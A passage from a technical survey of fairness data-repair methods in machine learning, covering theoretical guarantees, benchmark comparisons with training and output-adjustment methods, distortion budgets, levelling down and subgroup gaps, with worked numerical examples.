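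Their proof gives the allowance in full. With probability 1 − β, a group's repaired rate in the population, divided by the target rate, lies between (1 − ε)e^(−h) and (1 + ε)e^h, where

h = √( (3 / (n s)) × log( (1/β) × (e(n + m)/m)^m ) ).

Here m is the number of possible original records, counting the group as part of the record, and s is the share of the repaired data in the smallest combination of group and label.

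In the preprint's COMPAS experiment, m is 144. If s were 3%, reducing h to 0.1 with 95% confidence would take about 18 million records, but the dataset has about 5,000. Even with h = 0.1, a limit of 10% above the target becomes about 22%.

The formula covers the worst case, and typical errors are much smaller. In a random sample of 1,000 people from a group with a true rate of 40%, the observed rate is typically off by about 1.5 percentage points. With only 50 people, the typical error is about 7 points, which can easily exceed the gap the repair was supposed to close. The formula accounts for this through s, so if the rarest combination made up 0.3% of the data instead of 3%, h would be about three times as large.

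Calmon and colleagues suggest merging categories when there are many possible records and few people. They also warn that discrimination is hard even to verify in groups with too little data, so controlling it there may not be meaningful. Their result covers only sampling error, not changes in the population since the data holder collected the sample.

### Guarantees for other people's models

Sohn and colleagues' theorems compare two models trained on the same repaired data. The data manager trains one together with the repair map, and a user later trains the other. The main assumption is that the manager's class of models includes every model the user might choose. For example, neural networks can represent every linear model. A large enough network can also approximate any continuous function, so Sohn and colleagues recommend a flexible network for the manager.

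They first limit how much worse the user's model can fit the repaired data:

user's loss ≤ manager's loss + 2 M_l δY + M_l (M_k + M) δX + g.

The three M's are maximum slopes. M_l is how fast the loss can change as a prediction or label changes. M_k is how fast the user's predictions could change with the features if the user had trained on the original data. M is the corresponding slope for the manager's best model for predicting the original labels from the repaired features. The last term, g, is how much worse the user's type of model does than the manager's on the original data.

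The proof compares the model a user trains on the repaired data with the one they would have trained on the original data. The new model fits the repaired data at least as well as the old one, because the user could always have chosen the old one. The repair moves features by at most δX on average and labels by at most δY, so the old model's loss cannot rise much if it changes only gradually with the features and labels.

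Suppose the loss is the absolute error, so M_l is 1, and the other two slopes are each 2. With δX = 0.05 and δY = 0.1, the user's loss could exceed the manager's by 0.4 plus g. That is a weak guarantee for a yes-or-no label, since always predicting 50% gives a loss of only 0.5. Scoring the user's model against the original labels instead of the altered ones changes the 2 in the formula to a 3, which adds 0.1 to the bound.

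The second theorem is about fairness. A model's fairness gain is the fall in ρ, its predictions' dependence on A, between training on the original data and training on the repaired data. Sohn and colleagues prove that

user's gain ≥ manager's gain − u − d(manager's predictions, user's predictions) − B/λF.

Here u is how much higher ρ was for the manager's original model than for the user's, d is the correlation-based distance from the paper's first theorem, and B is the extra loss that the previous formula allows. When the models make yes-or-no predictions, the last term is unnecessary, because the paper's proof shows that ρ for two such models can differ by at most the distance d between their predictions.

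Even without that term, the condition for a guaranteed gain is strict. Suppose both original models had a ρ of 0.30 and the repair lowers the manager's ρ to 0.05. The user is guaranteed a gain only if d is below 0.25, which requires a correlation of about 0.97 between the two models' predictions. If each model selects 45% of the 200 people in the running example, they can disagree about at most two of them.

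Sohn and colleagues also give a version that replaces this distance with the sum of the two models' distances from the repaired labels. In the same example, both models would need a correlation of about 0.99 with those labels. The classifiers in their experiments had AUCs of 0.70 to 0.93 on the original data, so they are probably far from that. A user's model can still become fairer when the condition fails, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

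The theorem is more useful for choosing settings. It suggests choosing repairs whose labels are easy to predict, because accurate models tend to agree with each other. Sohn and colleagues recommend a large λF or a positive δY when the original labels are hard to predict. If the labels are already easy to predict, a manager can usually leave them unchanged.

The same guarantees cover features that users calculate from the repaired ones, such as a ratio of debt to income. A model that uses the ratio is still a function of the repaired features, so the theorems apply as long as the manager's class contains that function. They no longer apply if the user adds data from another source, such as postcodes.

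### When the assumptions fail

The limits on slope exclude some popular models. A decision tree might approve everyone with an income above $30,000 and reject everyone else, so moving an income from $29,999 to $30,001 reverses the decision. No finite limit on slope allows such a jump, so a small δX doesn't ensure that the predictions change little. Boosted trees, which add up many small trees, have the same problem. Sohn and colleagues acknowledge that tree-based models may not meet the condition.

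They also assume that the manager and the user train with the same loss function, which is often untrue. They expect a difference in loss functions to have a modest effect, since a model rarely behaves very differently under another reasonable loss.

Having to repair new records may be a bigger obstacle, because the user needs the manager's map as well as the dataset. Sohn and colleagues acknowledge that this may complicate distributing the data, and they leave the case where users don't have the map to future work.

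*FARE* needs no assumption about the user's model. It uses a decision tree to sort records into a limited number of cells, then makes all records in a cell identical. The largest possible gap between the groups then depends only on how their members are spread over the cells. The income example has two cells, and the high-income one holds 70% of group a and 30% of group b, so no model can produce a gap of more than 40 points. The published certificate adds a margin for sampling error.

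*FARE* tested this on health records with 24 classifiers, half of them trained to be as unfair as possible. The network used in the main evaluation had a gap of 26.2 points, but some of the others had larger gaps, including some trained only for accuracy. Testing a repair with only one type of model can thus understate the unfairness that users will get. All the gaps stayed below the certified maximum of 39.1 points. The method's disadvantage is that it has no distortion budget to limit how far a record moves when it takes on its cell's values.

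### Five classifiers on three datasets

Sohn and colleagues tested their repair on three datasets with five standard classifiers: a random forest, a neural network, boosted trees, a nearest-neighbour model, and a linear support vector machine with extra nonlinear features calculated from the repaired ones.

| Dataset | Label | Sensitive attribute | Feature budgets δX | Label budget δY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
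| Adult | Income above $50,000 | Sex | 0.01, 0.10, 0.30 | 0 |
| ACSEmployment | Has a job | Disability | 0.01, 0.05, 0.10 | 0 |
| ACSPublicCoverage | Has public health insurance | Disability | 0.01, 0.05, 0.10 | 0.1 |

The last two are census survey data from California. These are the settings for demographic parity with one binary attribute. Sohn and colleagues also tested equalized odds, and combinations of the attribute with race. They repeated everything on five random splits of the data, each holding out 20% of the records for evaluation. They repaired the features of the held-out records too. They chose λF from four values for a good trade-off between fairness and accuracy. They don't mention using separate data for that choice, so the results may be slightly inflated.

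Their measure of unfairness adds up the relative gaps between each group's selection rate and the overall rate. The original labels in the running example, with rates of 60% and 30% around an average of 45%, would score 0.67. To measure consistency, Sohn and colleagues took the standard deviation of this score across the five classifiers. A low value means users would get similar levels of unfairness whichever classifier they chose, though those levels could still be high.

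For ACSPublicCoverage, they compared this spread with and without label changes. The numbers in brackets show how much the spread varied between runs.

| Feature budget δX | Spread with δY = 0 | Spread with δY = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.287 (±0.109) | 0.181 (±0.019) |
| 0.05 | 0.292 (±0.008) | 0.207 (±0.007) |
| 0.10 | 0.128 (±0.011) | 0.115 (±0.011) |

Label changes reduced the spread at every budget. The largest drop, from 0.287 to 0.181 at the smallest budget, is the least certain because the spread without label changes varied so much between runs; the drop at the middle budget is much clearer. On the unrepaired data, the spread calculated from the classifiers' average scores is about 0.56, nearly all of it due to the nearest-neighbour model. Without that model it is about 0.11, so a single unusual classifier can dominate this measure.

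The label changes also raised the AUC of both the neural network and the random forest at every budget, but only as measured against the altered labels.

Sohn and colleagues found that their repair usually gave more consistent results than Zeng and colleagues' label flips, which worked well with boosted trees but failed badly with the nearest-neighbour model. Zeng and colleagues' theorem describes the best possible classifier on the altered labels, and a nearest-neighbour model may be far from that. Methods that change the data without targeting a particular prediction task were about as consistent as the repair.

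Some of the repair's own results were much less consistent, especially at the middle budget on the two census survey datasets. Sohn and colleagues used a second measure here, which compares the groups' whole distributions of scores and so does not depend on a cut-off. On ACSPublicCoverage without label changes, the spread on this measure rose from 0.050 to 0.123 and then fell to 0.054 as the budget grew. The theorems do not predict this rise and fall, since their limits on the differences between models only get looser as δX grows.

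When Sohn and colleagues left out the boosted trees, consistency generally improved, and the high values at the middle budget fell sharply. They take this as a sign that smoothness matters, but the evidence is weak because removing any classifier with unusual results would reduce the spread. They did not measure how smooth the classifiers were or report results with each of the others left out. The predictions of random forests also jump, although averaging over many trees makes each jump smaller.

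### Repairing for one frozen model

In Sohn and colleagues' method, the manager keeps retraining a model while the repair map is being learned. A simpler method keeps one model fixed and alters its inputs until its predictions become fairer. *Fairness-aware Adversarial Perturbation Towards Bias Mitigation for Deployed Deep Models* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2022) introduces this method, called FAAP, for image classifiers that are already in use and can't be retrained. One network makes small changes to each photograph, and a second tries to detect the person's sex from the classifier's internal representation of the changed photograph. The first network learns to prevent this detection without spoiling the classifier's predictions.

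Wang and colleagues used FAAP with a classifier that detects blond hair in CelebA photographs. It reduced the difference in error rates between men and women from 0.53 to 0.10, while accuracy fell from 95.6% to 94.5%. The changes also carried over to models they had no access to. When they trained FAAP on two of their own smile classifiers and sent the altered photographs to commercial services from Alibaba and Baidu, the difference in error rates fell from about 0.10 to 0.04 in both. Those services had been trained on other images, so this does not show what happens when someone trains a new model on the altered photographs.

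Sohn and colleagues tested this by repairing the images with each method and then training a new classifier on them. The new classifier was a version of the original network with half as many filters. The label was again blond hair, and the goal was again equalized odds. Before any repair, their unfairness score was 0.389 for the original network and 0.342 for the smaller one. The table shows how much each repair lowered the score, with standard errors in brackets.

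| Feature budget δX | Method | Fall for the manager's model | Fall for the newly trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | Sohn and colleagues | 0.117 (±0.038) | 0.229 (±0.034) |
| 0.010 | FAAP | 0.190 (±0.043) | about 0 (±0.075) |
| 0.015 | Sohn and colleagues | 0.207 (±0.043) | 0.231 (±0.039) |
| 0.015 | FAAP | 0.160 (±0.030) | −0.067 (±0.079) |

FAAP made the frozen model fairer but did not clearly make the new one fairer. A likely reason is that its changes exploit how one particular network processes an image, and a network trained on the altered images can learn to use other signs of the person's sex. Sohn and colleagues' map has to work on a model that is still learning from the altered images, so it cannot rely on the weaknesses of one fixed network. Their method reduced accuracy slightly more than FAAP did. At the larger budget, the new classifier's AUC was 0.971 with their method,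 0.979 with FAAP and 0.981 without repair.

For this comparison, Sohn and colleagues froze the classifier in their own algorithm and kept their fairness penalty, rather than running Wang and colleagues' system, FAAP. The result is therefore more about frozen models in general than about FAAP. The new classifier was also an easy test of their theory, because it was a smaller version of the same network and so met the assumption that the manager's model class contains the user's. They did not test the repaired photographs on a different kind of network.

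## How much accuracy does a repair cost?

Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable. If two groups have different rates of positive labels and a model selects both groups at the same rate, its predictions must differ from some of those labels, whether the equal rates come from repairing the data, changing the training or adjusting the outputs. Any further loss depends on the data and the method. Researchers disagree about whether lower accuracy on these labels is a drawback, because the labels may themselves be unfair.

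### The minimum number of errors

False positives push a group's selection rate above its rate of positive labels, and false negatives push it below. The two can cancel out, but the selection rate can never differ from the label rate by more than the group's total error rate. If a model selects a share r of both groups in the running example, then

error rate in group a ≥ |r − 0.6|,

error rate in group b ≥ |r − 0.3|.

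For any r, these two distances add up to at least 0.3, the difference between the groups' base rates (their rates of positive labels). The groups are equal in size, so the average error is at least 15%, which matches the 30 contradicted labels out of 200 in the first section. The choice of r determines how the errors are split between the groups. At r = 0.6, a model can make no errors on group a and be wrong about 30% of group b. At r = 0.45, each group has an error rate of 15%.

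The minimum error is lower if one group is small or if the rule is looser than exact parity. If group b made up only 10% of the people, a model could select 60% of each group and be wrong about 30% of group b, which is an overall error of 3%. The 80% rule requires only 18 extra positives in group b, so the average error can be as low as 9%.

This minimum applies to a model's total errors, including those it would have made anyway. In Adult, about a third of the people are women, and 31% of men and 11% of women have high incomes, so exact parity requires an error rate of at least about 7%. The logistic regression that Zeng and colleagues tested had an error rate of 15.9%, and bringing it close to parity raised this only to 18.0%. A model that makes many mistakes can reach parity partly by changing which people it misclassifies.

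### Are the recorded labels the right standard?

Suppose 60 people in group b deserved a positive label, but biased officials gave one to only 30 of them. A model that selects the 60 deserving people in each group makes no mistakes, but it has 30 errors when tested against the recorded labels. A model that reproduces those labels gets a perfect score on the same test, even though it wrongly rejects 30 people. If the labels instead accurately record whether people repaid a loan, the 30 extra people selected did not repay, and the measured errors are actual mistakes.

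Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025), in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, argue that a repaired model should instead be tested against an imagined fair world, in which the sensitive attribute has no causal effect on the outcome, either directly or through other variables. Base rates are equal in that world, so the minimum above is zero. Equal base rates also make it possible for an imperfect model to have equal false positive rates, equal false negative rates and predictive parity (a positive prediction is equally likely to be correct in each group) all at once, which is impossible when base rates differ.

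They simulated 25 lending datasets in two versions, one in which group membership affected people's finances and repayment and one in which it did not. They trained models on the unfair version with increasingly strong penalties for violating parity. As parity improved, the models' AUC fell on the unfair data but rose on the fair data.

The fair world can be observed only in a simulation, so Leininger and colleagues approximate it by repairing the data. They use two methods, fairadapt and residual-based warping, which, like quantile repair, keep people's ranks. Both follow a causal graph, a diagram of which variables affect which. They change all the variables that the sensitive attribute affects, including the label, so that group membership no longer influences them. The real data were 83,808 mortgage applications from Wisconsin in 2022, in which lenders approved 67.9% of white applicants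 and 48.6% of Black applicants.

| Data for training and testing | Gap in positive predictions | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, unfair world | 0.175 | 0.887 |
| Simulation, fair world | 0.013 | 0.897 |
| Simulation, fairadapt | 0.018 | 0.886 |
| Simulation, warping | 0.018 | 0.893 |
| Mortgages, unrepaired | 0.191 | 0.716 |
| Mortgages, fairadapt | 0.011 | 0.712 |
| Mortgages, warping | 0.006 | 0.713 |

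The gap almost disappears and the AUC hardly changes, but each row uses its own labels. The last two rows show how well a model predicts repaired approvals, not how many of a lender's actual decisions it would match.

To check a repair without seeing the fair world, Leininger and colleagues test models trained on unrepaired data against the repaired data. If AUC rises as the parity penalty gets stronger, they take this as a sign that the repair worked. AUC rose only slightly for the mortgages. The check is fairly weak, because almost any change that gave the groups equal approval rates would favour models that treat the groups equally, even if it approved the wrong people.

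Leininger and colleagues acknowledge that their argument also depends on two assumptions. The first is that every effect of group membership on the outcome is unjust, whereas other researchers would allow some effects to remain. The second is that the causal graph is correct, and they tested only simple graphs with few variables. Their argument is strongest when the label is someone's decision, as in the mortgage data, which record whether the lender approved the loan rather than whether the borrower repaid it.

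A careful evaluation would therefore report accuracy against the recorded labels and explain how reliable those labels are. The measurements below use recorded labels unless otherwise noted.

### The cost of a task-tailored repair

Sohn and colleagues first trained ordinary models on unrepaired data, which shows how much unfairness there was to remove. The table gives results for two of their five classifiers, with unfairness again measured by the groups' relative gaps from the overall selection rate.

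| Dataset | Neural network, AUC / unfairness | Random forest, AUC / unfairness |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.879 / 0.83 | 0.891 / 0.76 |
| ACSEmployment | 0.878 / 0.65 | 0.862 / 0.58 |
| ACSPublicCoverage | 0.725 / 1.07 | 0.727 / 0.94 |

ACSPublicCoverage was the hardest dataset to predict and the most unequal. The loss of accuracy from the repair is also clearest there, because Sohn and colleagues published the AUC at each feature budget with the labels unchanged.

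| Feature budget δX | Neural network AUC | Random forest AUC |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0.725 | 0.727 |
| 0.01 | 0.715 | 0.731 |
| 0.05 | 0.674 | 0.706 |
| 0.10 | 0.658 | 0.678 |

The smallest repair budget barely reduced AUC. The largest lowered the neural network's AUC by 0.067, which is about 30% of its advantage over random guessing (an AUC of 0.5). The random forest lost about 22% of its advantage.

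Sohn and colleagues present the matching parity results as trade-off curves, which plot AUC against unfairness for each method and classifier at three settings. Across the three datasets, they judge their curves generally slightly better than those of competing data repairs, with exceptions. Reweighing did well with boosted trees but worse with the other classifiers. Zeng and colleagues' label flips did well with the linear model, but on ACSPublicCoverage some changes to their setting made predictions less fair and less accurate. MultiFair, which blends the records of people from different groups, covered a narrower range of fairness. A method that generates artificial records lost more accuracy in most cases, and its results varied much more between runs.

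Comparing curves by eye is difficult when they cross, so Sohn and colleagues also calculate a hypervolume score. They plot each setting in a square, with 1 − AUC on one axis and unfairness, rescaled from 0 to 1, on the other. The best corner is (0, 0) and the worst is (1, 1). The score is the area containing all points that are worse on both axes than at least one of the method's settings.

For example, a setting with an AUC of 0.90 and an unfairness of 0.10 covers an area of 0.90 × (1 − 0.10) = 0.81. Adding a second setting, with an AUC of 0.95 and an unfairness of 0.15, raises the total to 0.8525. A third setting with an AUC of 0.80 and an unfairness of 0.20 adds nothing, because the first has a higher AUC and lower unfairness.

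Sohn and colleagues' method generally had the highest hypervolume and reweighing the lowest, which they attribute to reweighing having only one setting. A data holder who needs only one repaired dataset may not care about having several settings. A model that guesses at random and treats the groups identically covers half the square, so even a useless model can have a hypervolume of 0.5. The curves are a better guide for someone who already knows how much unfairness they will accept.

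### Scores that only read the labels

Oldfield and colleagues' benchmark, FairPrep, scores a dataset before anyone trains a model on it. The table gives the disparate impact ratio of the labels after each of three methods.

| Dataset | Original | Calmon and colleagues' program | Quantile repair | Reweighing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.360 | 0.816 | 0.360 | 1.000 |
| COMPAS | 0.788 | 0.906 | 0.788 | 1.000 |
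| German credit | 0.897 | 0.927 | 0.897 | 1.000 |

Calmon and colleagues' program raised Adult and COMPAS above the 80% threshold. On COMPAS, the total number of positive labels barely changed, from 2,795 to 2,793. Oldfield and colleagues also measured consistency, the extent to which people with similar features have the same label. It fell slightly on Adult, from 0.719 to 0.700, and rose slightly on COMPAS, from 0.595 to 0.610, so the program did not assign labels at random.

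Quantile repair leaves the ratio unchanged because it edits only features, and the ratio depends only on labels. The ratio would be the same however well the repair worked, so it cannot support Oldfield and colleagues' conclusion that the repair's changes are not enough to correct entrenched disparities. A fair test needs a trained model. In del Barrio and colleagues' experiment on Adult, repairing features one at a time brought a model's predictions close to parity. Reweighing's perfect score is equally uninformative, since its weights equalise the label rates by design.

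None of these ratios measures accuracy. Oldfield and colleagues report predictions for only one case, a logistic regression on the reweighed Adult data. Its balanced accuracy stayed close to the original. For the 2017 program, the evidence on accuracy still comes mainly from its own conference experiments, where it lost some AUC on both datasets.

### Changing the training instead

Sohn and colleagues compared their repair with two methods that build fairness into training. One trains a neural network with a penalty on ρ, the same measure of dependence their repair uses. The other, exponentiated gradient, trains a series of models under a fairness constraint and picks one at random for each prediction. Both tended to have slightly better trade-off curves than the repair. Sohn and colleagues had expected this, because these methods adjust the final model directly, while a repair can influence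 it only through the data.

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), an overview of the field, also says that training methods typically achieve the best trade-off. It says methods that change the data often lack strong guarantees about how much accuracy they will lose. Sohn and colleagues' first theorem does limit the loss, but the limit is too loose to help much in practice.

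### Adjusting the outputs instead

Adjusting a finished model's predictions is simpler, and it may work as well as any other method. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, trained 11,000 models on five large US census datasets and a medical survey to test whether newer methods improve on it. They measured fairness by equalized odds, and their main experiments compared four racial groups.

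Cruz and Hardt thought earlier comparisons had been unfair in two ways. Researchers often gave the rival methods a better underlying model, and they often required exactly equal error rates from output adjustment while allowing the rivals a gap. To correct the first problem, Cruz and Hardt "unprocessed" every model. They chose a separate cut-off for each group's scores, aiming only for accuracy, to measure how good the scores were without any fairness requirement. They then took the model with the most accurate scores and adjusted its cut-offs to meet each possible limit on the error-rate gap. On each census dataset, this one model matched or beat all 1,000 models they had trained, whatever the limit.

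This is strong evidence for adjusting outputs but weaker evidence against data repair, because Cruz and Hardt tested only two methods that change the data. One was Learned Fair Representations, which achieved fairness but lost a lot of accuracy. The other removes ordinary correlations between the features and the sensitive attribute. They did not test any repair with a distortion budget, or use image or text data.

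Theory explains part of the result. Hardt and colleagues had proved that if a model's scores are close to the best possible, adjusting them is close to optimal under equalized odds. Cruz and Hardt acknowledge counterexamples in other cases, but think they do not arise in the datasets they used. *Meta Optimality for Demographic Parity Constrained Regression via Post-Processing* (2025) proves a similar result for numerical predictions under demographic parity. Adjusting a model's outputs can be minimax optimal, meaning that no method can guarantee substantially less error in the worst case. Practitioners can then focus on building the best ordinary model and adjust its outputs afterwards.

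*Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) cites a 2017 result that adjusting a model's outputs cannot always reach the best accuracy under equalized odds. It proposes training the model's internal features so that later adjustment works well at any level of fairness. It also notes that for yes-or-no predictions, theorists have described the trade-off under demographic parity only in special settings.

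Simply combining the two kinds of method does not seem to help much. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) trained models with a fairness method until the gap fell below a threshold, then adjusted their outputs. On two datasets, the combination generally did better than one method alone and worse than the other.

Access to the sensitive attribute can also make a large difference. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) tried 10,000 pairs of cut-offs, with one cut-off per group, and the best pairs clearly beat a training method that could not use the attribute. That method had still, in effect, learned to apply different cut-offs to the two groups, presumably by using other features as proxies, so hiding the attribute from a model doesn't ensure that it holds everyone to the same standard.

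### The comparison on private synthetic data

The July 2026 benchmark by Angelozzi and Arcolezi is the most direct comparison of all three approaches, despite its special setting. It covers three classifiers and twelve levels of privacy, with 20 repetitions of each. To combine accuracy and fairness in one number, they measure the distance from a perfect result:

score = √( 0.5 × (1 − accuracy)² + 0.5 × gap² ).

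The gap is the difference between the groups in either selection rates or true positive rates, and some comparisons replace accuracy with the F1-score, another measure of predictive performance. Lower scores are better. The study compared the scores of the best method of each kind in 11,088 matched pairs. Output adjustment beat data repair in 72.8% of them and training methods in 79.2%. Its average advantage over data repair was 0.020, about what a model with 80% accuracy would gain by narrowing its gap from 15 percentage points to 10.

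The data repairs in this test were reweighing, quantile repair and Learned Fair Representations, so the results are not direct evidence about the budgeted methods of Calmon and colleagues or Sohn and colleagues. Quantile repair barely changed the predictions. Angelozzi and Arcolezi suspect that their uniform data preparation did not suit quantile repair, which may explain why it did much worse here than in del Barrio and colleagues' experiment.

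Output adjustment also seemed to have an advantage, because Angelozzi and Arcolezi tuned it on real records while the other methods had only synthetic ones. The ranking stayed the same when they repeated the test with tuning records that also had privacy protection. But the result depends on the definition of fairness. Across all the fairness methods, the gap in selection rates between the groups narrowed in 74.4% of comparisons with unadjusted models, but the gap in accuracy narrowed in only 40% and grew by 2 percentage points on average.

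### When changing the inputs can do better

By contrast, Khodadadian and colleagues proved that a repair can reproduce the decision probabilities of any adjustment to a fixed classifier's outputs, provided the classifier is certain to accept one possible record and certain to reject another. For example, if the adjustment would accept a particular person with probability 0.7, the repair replaces that person's features with those of the surely accepted record 70% of the time and with those of the surely rejected record otherwise.

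The repair can sometimes do better than the output adjustment in their comparison because it can use all of a person's features, while the adjustment uses only the person's group and the classifier's yes-or-no prediction. If the classifier often rejects a type of person in the disadvantaged group who usually has a positive label, the repair can identify and correct those mistakes. Cruz and Hardt's adjustment is harder to beat because it uses the classifier's scores, which carry more information than a yes or no.

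The proof sets no limit on how much the repair can change a record, so the repair may replace a long and varied credit history with one of two standard records. A distortion budget would rule out many of these replacements and so reduce the possible gain in accuracy.

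## What does a budget promise to each person?

A distortion budget is meant to protect the people whose records a repair changes. How strongly it protects them depends on what it limits. Sohn and colleagues' method limits the average change across the dataset, while Calmon and colleagues' program limits the expected change for each kind of record.

### Average limits and limits for each kind of record

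Suppose a dataset records income on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 stands for $200,000, and the budget allows an average change of 0.1. A repair could meet this budget by changing everyone's income by $20,000. It could also meet it by leaving 90% of incomes unchanged and changing the other 10% by the full 1.0, from $200,000 to nothing or the reverse.

A limit on the average change protects small groups least. If a group makes up 5% of the dataset, moving every member by 1.0 uses only half of an average budget of 0.1, which is why Calmon and colleagues set a separate limit for each kind of record. Sohn and colleagues can give each feature its own budget, but the same tenth of the people could still receive the large changes to every feature. Limiting the average of the squared changes protects people more. A limit of 0.01 on that average still lets everyone move by 0.1, but it lets at most 1%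 of people move by 1.0.

Because Calmon and colleagues' map is random, their limit applies only to the expected change. With c = 0.1 on the income scale, a person could still face a 10% chance of a change of 1.0. In general, the chance of a change of at least t is no more than c/t, so the chance of a change of 0.5 or more can be up to 20%. The risk grows if the map draws a new record every time someone applies. Over five applications, a 10% chance each time becomes a 41% chance of at least one such change. A data holder can avoid this by drawing once per person and keeping the result.

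A data holder can rule out a large change completely only by forbidding it, as Calmon and colleagues did for age changes of more than a decade in the Adult dataset. Their 5% limit on one-decade changes still allows about 2,000 such changes in a dataset of 40,000 people.

A fixed map like Sohn and colleagues' changes each record by exactly the expected amount, so a limit on each record's expected change would also limit its actual change. Their method sets no such limit, but the data holder can check for large changes before release.

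### Different records for identical people

Under a random map, one of two people with identical records can keep a good repayment history while the other loses it.

One reply is that both people had the same odds, which is all that Dwork and colleagues' rule of similar treatment requires. This is fairly convincing for training data, where one changed label has little effect on a model trained on thousands of records. It is weaker for new applicants, because the decision about each of them depends on the draw. It also doesn't cover people who match in everything except their group, because the map deliberately gives them different odds.

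A fixed map gives identical people in the same group identical records. However, either the problem of finding the best map is no longer convex, so a solver may not find it, or, in some optimal-transport repairs, the groups are no longer exactly equal.

Chance can also enter through training. In *When mitigating bias is unfair*, Krco, Laugel and colleagues (2023) ran several fairness methods ten times each and compared the predictions with those of an ordinary model. On COMPAS, Learned Fair Representations changed the predictions of 24.5% of people in an average run, but only 3.3% of people had their predictions changed in all ten runs. On Adult, the figures were 11.7% and 2.4%. For most of the people this method affected, whether their prediction changed depended on which run the data holder kept. Using a separate cut-off for each group was much more consistent on COMPAS, changing predictions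 for 16.0% of people in an average run and 13.5% in all ten.

Whose predictions change also depends on the method. Krco and colleagues tuned their methods to similar levels of accuracy and fairness, yet fewer than 9% of the people whose prediction changed under at least one method saw it change under every method.

### Parity by lowering one group's outcomes

A repair can equalise two groups by making the better-off group worse off. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this levelling down and object to it when one group's losses don't help the other. They argue that it causes needless harm, especially in areas such as medicine, and shows a lack of equal concern for the people affected. It also fails under many theories of justice, including those that give priority to the worst-off and those that are based on whether everyone has enough.

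An average budget for labels cannot distinguish levelling down from the alternatives. In the running example, reaching parity takes 30 label changes whether the shared rate is 30%, 60% or anything in between.

| Positive labels after repair, a / b | Lowered in a | Raised in b | Average label change | Smallest per-record budget c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 / 30 | 30 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| 45 / 45 | 15 | 15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
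| 60 / 60 | 0 | 30 | 0.15 | 0.43 |

A per-record budget below 0.5 rules out the top row. Calmon and colleagues' objective also discourages the top row, because that repair lowers the overall share of positive labels from 45% to 30%, but it discourages the bottom row just as much. A data holder who wants to avoid lowering any labels has to forbid changes from positive to negative and accept the larger budget in the bottom row. Calmon and colleagues' COMPAS penalties had nearly this effect.

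Mittelstadt and colleagues instead propose a minimum rate that every group must reach. If the minimum in the example were 48%, group a could stay at 60% while group b rose to 48%, which would also satisfy the 80% rule. This constraint is linear in the probabilities of Calmon and colleagues' map, so adding it would keep their program convex.

If the number of positive decisions is fixed, one group cannot receive more of them unless the other receives fewer. If a bank has money for 90 loans and gives 15 more to group b, it must give 15 fewer to group a. Mittelstadt and colleagues' objection does not apply in this case, because the loss to one group makes the other's gain possible.

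Levelling down occurs in experiments. Goethals, Favier and Calders (*Reranking individuals*, 2024) ran Learned Fair Representations on Adult with its default settings. An ordinary model had predicted high incomes for 24.7% of people, with a gap of 26 percentage points between men and women. The repair reduced the gap to half a point, but it also reduced the share of people predicted to have high incomes to 0.5%. Accuracy fell only from 80.6% to 76.6%, because most people in Adult have low incomes, so someone checking only accuracy and parity could miss the problem. Oldfield and colleagues found that the same method often removed every positive label from Adult and COMPAS.

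The method did better when Krco and colleagues tuned its settings. The model then predicted high incomes for about 17% of both men and women. A method that reverses uncertain predictions reached similar accuracy and parity while predicting high incomes for only about 9%. Most of the methods they tested on Adult, including Learned Fair Representations, still worked mainly by turning men's positive predictions negative. About 15% of the changes from Learned Fair Representations widened the gap by turning men's predictions positive or women's negative.

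### Gaps within subgroups

Two groups can be at parity even when there are large gaps within them. Suppose half of each group in the running example is younger and half is older, and the repair changes only younger people's labels.

| Positive labels | Group a, before | Group a, after | Group b, before | Group b, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger (50 in each group) | 25 | 10 | 20 | 35 |
| Older (50 in each group) | 35 | 35 | 10 | 10 |
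| Total | 60 | 45 | 30 | 45 |

The groups are now equal overall, but older people in group b are no better off than before. Among younger people, the gap has grown from 10 percentage points to 50 and reversed direction. Massaging could produce this result if all the borderline cases were young. A per-record budget of 0.25 would prevent it, because the repair flips 15 of the 25 positive labels among younger people in group a.

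Something similar happens with real data. Krco and colleagues applied methods for reducing unfairness between the sexes to the Adult dataset, then split the results into ten age bands. For the methods they tuned, the lower of the selection rates for men and women was at least 90% of the higher one overall. Among people under 26, this ratio was below 50% for nearly every method. Few people that young earn more than $50,000, so these ratios are probably based on small numbers.

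Repairing data for one attribute can reduce fairness for another. In *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes* (2023), Chen, Sarro and colleagues tested eleven methods, including reweighing and quantile repair, on five datasets. Improving fairness for one attribute, such as sex, reduced it for the other, such as race, in 57.5% of cases on average and in 88.3% for the worst method. In 29.1% of cases, the reduction was statistically significant and large. Repairing the attributes one after the other doesn't solve this, because the second set of weights can undo the first.

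The alternative is to limit dependence for every combination of attributes at once. Chen and colleagues found that handling two attributes together reduced accuracy hardly more than handling one, although the effect on the F1-score roughly doubled. In the age example, making all four subgroups equal requires a per-record budget of at least 0.33, compared with 0.23 for parity between groups a and b alone.

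Joint limits also need more data. Three yes-or-no attributes create eight subgroups, so a dataset of 200 people would have an average of 25 in each, too few to tell most real gaps from sampling error. The limits cover only the subgroups that the data holder specifies. Calmon and colleagues point out that in the Adult dataset, where they limited dependence on race and sex, rates for particular combinations of age and education could change by more than ε.

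### Does the distortion measure capture similarity?

A budget protects people only if the distortion measure heavily penalizes the changes that matter to them, and experts can disagree about which changes those are. Calmon and colleagues treated changing a person's record to show a re-offence as almost unacceptable. Giddens and colleagues, who chose their penalties by "common sense and societal norms", repaired the same dataset with a measure that penalized adding and erasing a re-offence equally. Under their settings, a person who had not re-offended could have up to a 5% chance of being recorded as having done so.

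Even a good measure compares each person with their own repaired record, not directly with other people. If a repair may move credit scores by up to 15 points, two applicants who start 10 points apart can end up 40 points apart. When the measure is a true distance, the gap between two people can grow by at most the sum of their two changes. Calmon and colleagues' COMPAS penalties are not a true distance, because the penalty is 10,000 for moving two age bands at once but totals 2 for two moves of one band each.

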